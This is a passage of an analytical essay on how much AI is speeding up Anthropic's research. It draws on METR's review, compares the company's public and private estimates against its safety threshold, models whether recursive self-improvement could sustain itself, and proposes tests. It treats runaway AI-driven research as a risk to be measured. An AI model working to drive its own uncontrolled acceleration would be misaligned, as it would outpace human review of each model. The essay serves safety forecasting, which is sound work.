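
Anthropic had published several estimates of its pace before METR's review, some in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. The estimates differ in what they measure and which models they include.

| Document | Estimate |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | AI makes research significantly faster, but by less than 2 times |
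| August risk report, private version | just below 2 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 times |
| METR's review, November | 1.9 times |

Mowshowitz reports the two system-card figures. The first of the three figures, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, is a minimum, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes all three, so the rise may not mean that the pace is increasing from month to month.

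Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a factor of 2. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

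Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but they leave different impressions. A reader who learns that a company is below its safety threshold will probably assume there is some margin. Since the uncertainty in such estimates is far larger than the 0.03 margin here, the public wording sounded more confident than the private version.

METR had also found problems with an earlier report, Anthropic's February risk report. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but said that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A company that checks only whether a model can replace its researchers could double its pace of research without noticing a change in risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as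 a negative one, a small error that matters more because the survey covered only 16 people.

METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

The question is difficult partly because "a doubling caused by AI" can mean at least three things. The figures below assume that AI causes 80% of any increase and that the contributions of AI and other causes add together.

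| What has to double | Overall pace needed |
|---|---|
| The company's pace, whatever the cause | 2 times |
| AI adds as much progress as the company used to make in total | 2.25 times |
| The pace with AI is twice what it would be without AI's additional help | about 2.7 times |

METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below the first of these and well below the third, though its confidence interval includes all three. The first is the right one for someone who cares mainly about how soon dangerous abilities might arrive, because a model that arrives early is equally dangerous whether AI or new employees caused the speed-up. The third is more relevant to judging whether AI is beginning to drive its own development.

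Anthropic's policy also covers a doubling that the company only anticipates, so its decision to treat the threshold as reached doesn't settle which meaning fits best. Acting early still seems sensible, since unnecessary safeguards would take some time and money, while missing a real doubling would leave the company with protections designed for slower progress.

### Separating the causes

Reviews at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies would help most if METR or another reviewer used the same methods at each. All the companies should use one index, date their models by when they became available internally, and report staff numbers, chips for experiments and agent use for the same months. If AI is the main cause, companies whose researchers began to rely on agents earlier should generally have sped up earlier. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, the speedups should instead follow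 improvements in reinforcement learning. A handful of companies is too few for reliable statistics, but if OpenAI and Google showed no new acceleration despite years of heavy agent use, it would be hard to argue that agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic.

Several reviewers should also examine the unredacted evidence from Anthropic. Three teams could sign the same confidentiality agreement as METR and estimate AI's share without seeing one another's work. If they arrived at 75%, 80% and 85%, the public could trust the result much more, even without seeing the secret data. Estimates of 30%, 60% and 90% would show that the evidence can't support a precise figure. At least one team should include people who doubt METR's conclusion, since reviewers from the same small field may share assumptions about how research works.

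Both methods are retrospective, so people can fit an explanation to what has already happened. Forecasts are harder to adjust afterwards. Anthropic already predicts how future models will perform, and gave METR access to some of these predictions. Anthropic could deposit each forecast with an outside organisation before the training run begins, along with its plans for hiring, chips and agent use. Supporters and critics of METR's estimate could deposit their own at the same time.

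The forecasts would need to cover at least a year. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would gain 14.5 points in six months. If better agents raised the pace by a quarter, they would gain about 18. That 3.6-point difference is only about twice the gap between the public models and the unreleased variants that dprkay identified, so choosing one version over the other could obscure much of it. After a year, the difference would be more than 7 points.

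Forecasts should also state what would happen if one of the causes changed. For example, a critic who attributes the speedup to hiring could predict that progress will slow when Anthropic stops adding researchers, even if its agents continue to improve. If the company then hired nobody for six months and its models kept improving at the same rate, the critic would have been wrong about the main cause, unless the researchers hired earlier had become more productive with experience.

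## Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Even if AI doubled Anthropic's pace within a year, a second doubling might not follow. That depends on how much a better model adds to research and how much harder the next improvement becomes.

Public statements often don't address whether the speed-up could sustain itself. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading AI developers think their technology has reached the singularity, which the article defines as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. A single lasting doubling of the pace of progress would meet that definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter term, "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that progress keeps getting faster even if the number of people, the number of chips and all other outside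 inputs stay the same.

### Four series that start the same way

The table shows invented yearly gains on an index like the ECI.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time doubling | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Rate that keeps rising | 15 | 30 | 42 | 59 | 82 |
| AI does all the research from year 3, strong feedback | 15 | 30 | 75 | 210 | 700 |
| AI does all the research from year 3, weak feedback | 15 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 35 |

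All four series are identical for the first two years. METR's data from Anthropic include only about one year of faster progress, which is still too little to distinguish these cases.

The last two rows both show full recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because even fully automated research can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

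### The feedback condition

In simplified notation, the strength of the loop is:

L = r × u × k

Progress sustains its own acceleration only if L is greater than 1. The three factors are:

- u is the proportional rise in research effort when the company's best model improves by one ECI point. Research effort combines the work of people, the work of AI agents and the chips used for experiments.
- r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, so doubling it halves the chips needed. If ideas quickly become harder to find, r is low.
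- k is the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

Suppose r is 1, k is 6.5, and people's work produces a model 10 points better than the last one. If each point adds 10% to research effort, L is 0.65. Those 10 points eventually lead to another 6.5, which lead to 4.2 more and then 2.7, and the gains shrink toward zero as the total approaches about 29 points. If each point adds 20%, L is 1.3. The first 10 points then lead to 13 more, followed by 17 and 22, and progress keeps speeding up without any new people or chips.

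An infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same idea to AI research with a "recursive reproduction number". It points out that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification.

A loop with L below 1 can still speed up progress considerably. If people and chips keep producing improvements at a steady rate, the loop eventually multiplies the overall pace by 1 / (1 − L). When L is 0.5, half the strength the loop would need to sustain itself, the pace doubles and then stays there.

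### An estimate of about half the necessary strength

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency had roughly tripled every year, as had companies' staff and chips. They estimate k at about 6.5 from the relationship between models' training compute and their ECI scores. With these values, L exceeds 1 only if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

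To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That puts L at about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but seemed to be strengthening.

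They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work. Research needs chips too, so research effort presumably rose by less. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the authors called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft.

The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates differ widely. The table keeps the other inputs the same.

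| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Rise in research effort needed per point | L, if AI makes staff 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

The highest estimate, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, would reverse the conclusion, but it fits poorly with the other inputs. Training compute has grown four to five times a year. Together, these two rates should add about 25 points a year to the best models' scores, but the best public models have gained about 15. A threefold gain in efficiency would fit much better, adding about 17 points a year.

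Naam argued in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the notation above, that puts L between 0.1 and 0.2, so each point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Sixteen points would then make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. This is compatible with the lower answers in METR's survey, in which technical workers said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. But a loop that weak would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%. If Naam is right, AI can't have caused most of the doubling at Anthropic, so his argument depends on rival explanations to METR's, such as better training methods or more chips for experiments.

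### Do the November figures change the estimate?

METR's report provides newer inputs for the same calculation. If r is 1, research effort would have to double every 4.5 points for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year, so research effort would have to double about every eight weeks.

The productivity gain that employees reported to METR doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, but over a few months. If the doubling took four months, the models improved by nearly 10 points in that time, and each point raised the reported gain by about 7%. L would then be a little under 0.5, even if the employees' answers were accurate and research sped up as much as their own work did.

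Estimating L from the pace of progress gives a similar answer. If AI's help has multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.6, as METR's attribution implies, L is about 0.4. Even if AI had tripled the pace, L would be only 0.67. However, these estimates assume that the loop has already had its full effect. A better model may take many months to influence its successors, so a stronger loop could produce similar figures early on.

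The November figures are therefore good evidence of feedback, but they don't show that it is now strong enough to sustain itself. They don't rule that out either, because nobody outside the companies knows r for 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than algorithms have improved, r has fallen below 1, and each point would have to add more than 15%.

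### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, computing power for experiments, and data. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its conclusion that it saw no evidence of significant ones over the next 12 months, and its warning that this leaves "a significant risk" of even faster acceleration. METR has little confidence in this assessment and says it may be missing important bottlenecks.

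This is consistent with the estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain the speed-up. A bottleneck would lower L, so the absence of one means only that L won't soon fall for that reason. If L is 0.5 and the loop meets no bottleneck, L stays at 0.5 and the pace settles at twice what it would be without the loop.

The acceleration can sustain itself only if L rises, most likely because AI takes over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A model that needs a person to choose every experiment can't make research much faster once that person is fully occupied. If the next model can choose experiments well itself, a few points of ability could suddenly speed up research a great deal. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up still came mainly from AI assisting people, so most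 of the rise in L may be yet to come.

Revenue can also strengthen the loop. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips, which help produce better models. This effect is left out of the 0.56 estimate and is slower than the loop through research, because chips and data centres take time to build. Local opposition can delay it further. In the United States, at least 20 data centre projects were cancelled after such opposition in the first three months of 2026. METR's list does not include this kind of obstacle.

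In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, said 8%. They answered before Anthropic's pace changed, so they might give higher figures today.

### How a strong loop could weaken

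L can also exceed 1 for a while and then fall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". This can happen when AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI halves the computing power one of them needs every year while the other stays the same. The total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. Efficiency rises by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 11% in the third, even though AI keeps improving its part at the same rate.

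Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. This matters because agents do best at this kind of optimisation task.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it works quickly until they are bare and then adds little. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is one place to look for this effect. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that a further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions by then. If newer agents can keep finding improvements in code that people have already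 optimised this heavily, they are not limited to the easy ones.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they are useful. Past algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. If this continues, a laboratory that automated all its research but couldn't get more chips might discover excellent methods that it couldn't fully use.

Finally, the loop might speed up progress only in skills whose results are easy to check. Models could then improve quickly at mathematics, programming and making algorithms more efficient, while improving only slowly at running projects with vague goals. AI research could speed up in this narrow sense with little effect on most other work. But an advance in the narrow skills, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, might also improve the others.

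### How fast a runaway could be

Even a loop that stays above 1 may not lead to the most extreme outcome, a curve that becomes vertical at a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this can happen only if the time needed to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero. For example, if one generation of models took nine months and each later generation took two thirds as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations would fit into 27 months.

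But if testing and training a new model always take at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, so a minimum time doesn't guarantee safety, though it would give people some time to examine each model before the next one arrives.

### What to look for by the end of 2027

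Anthropic's scores alone will provide some evidence. At a constant pace, its best models will gain about 29 points over the next year. A gain of 40 or more would suggest that the pace is still rising, unless the company had also begun adding staff and chips faster than before. Epoch AI has tested for acceleration by fitting different curves to past results and checking which best predicts results left out of the fit. Its candidates included a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. A test of whether the speed-up sustains itself should include a line with a single bend, because a single lasting doubling of the pace would also make a straight line predict poorly.

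A more direct test would measure u. A company could give randomly chosen research teams a model 5 points better than the one other teams were using. For the loop to sustain itself, those teams would have to get about 2.2 times as much research done as the others, assuming r is still 1. If they got 1.4 times as much done, L would be about 0.4. These results would be easy to distinguish, even in a trial with few teams.

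Full recursive self-improvement should also reduce the amount of work people do. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and AI does nearly all of it by the end of that year. In August 2026, none of the work in Anthropic's index had reached the level at which AI needs no person. If Todd is right, a growing share of the work should soon reach that level, and people should spend fewer hours on research decisions without progress slowing.

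Companies could also run the whole loop on a small scale. A model would have three months and a fixed number of chips to build a better small model without any human decisions. The new model would then try to build its own successor with the same time and chips, and outsiders would test every generation. One pair of results could be luck, so the companies should run many chains. If the gains typically shrank from one generation to the next, the loop would be fading even without human involvement.
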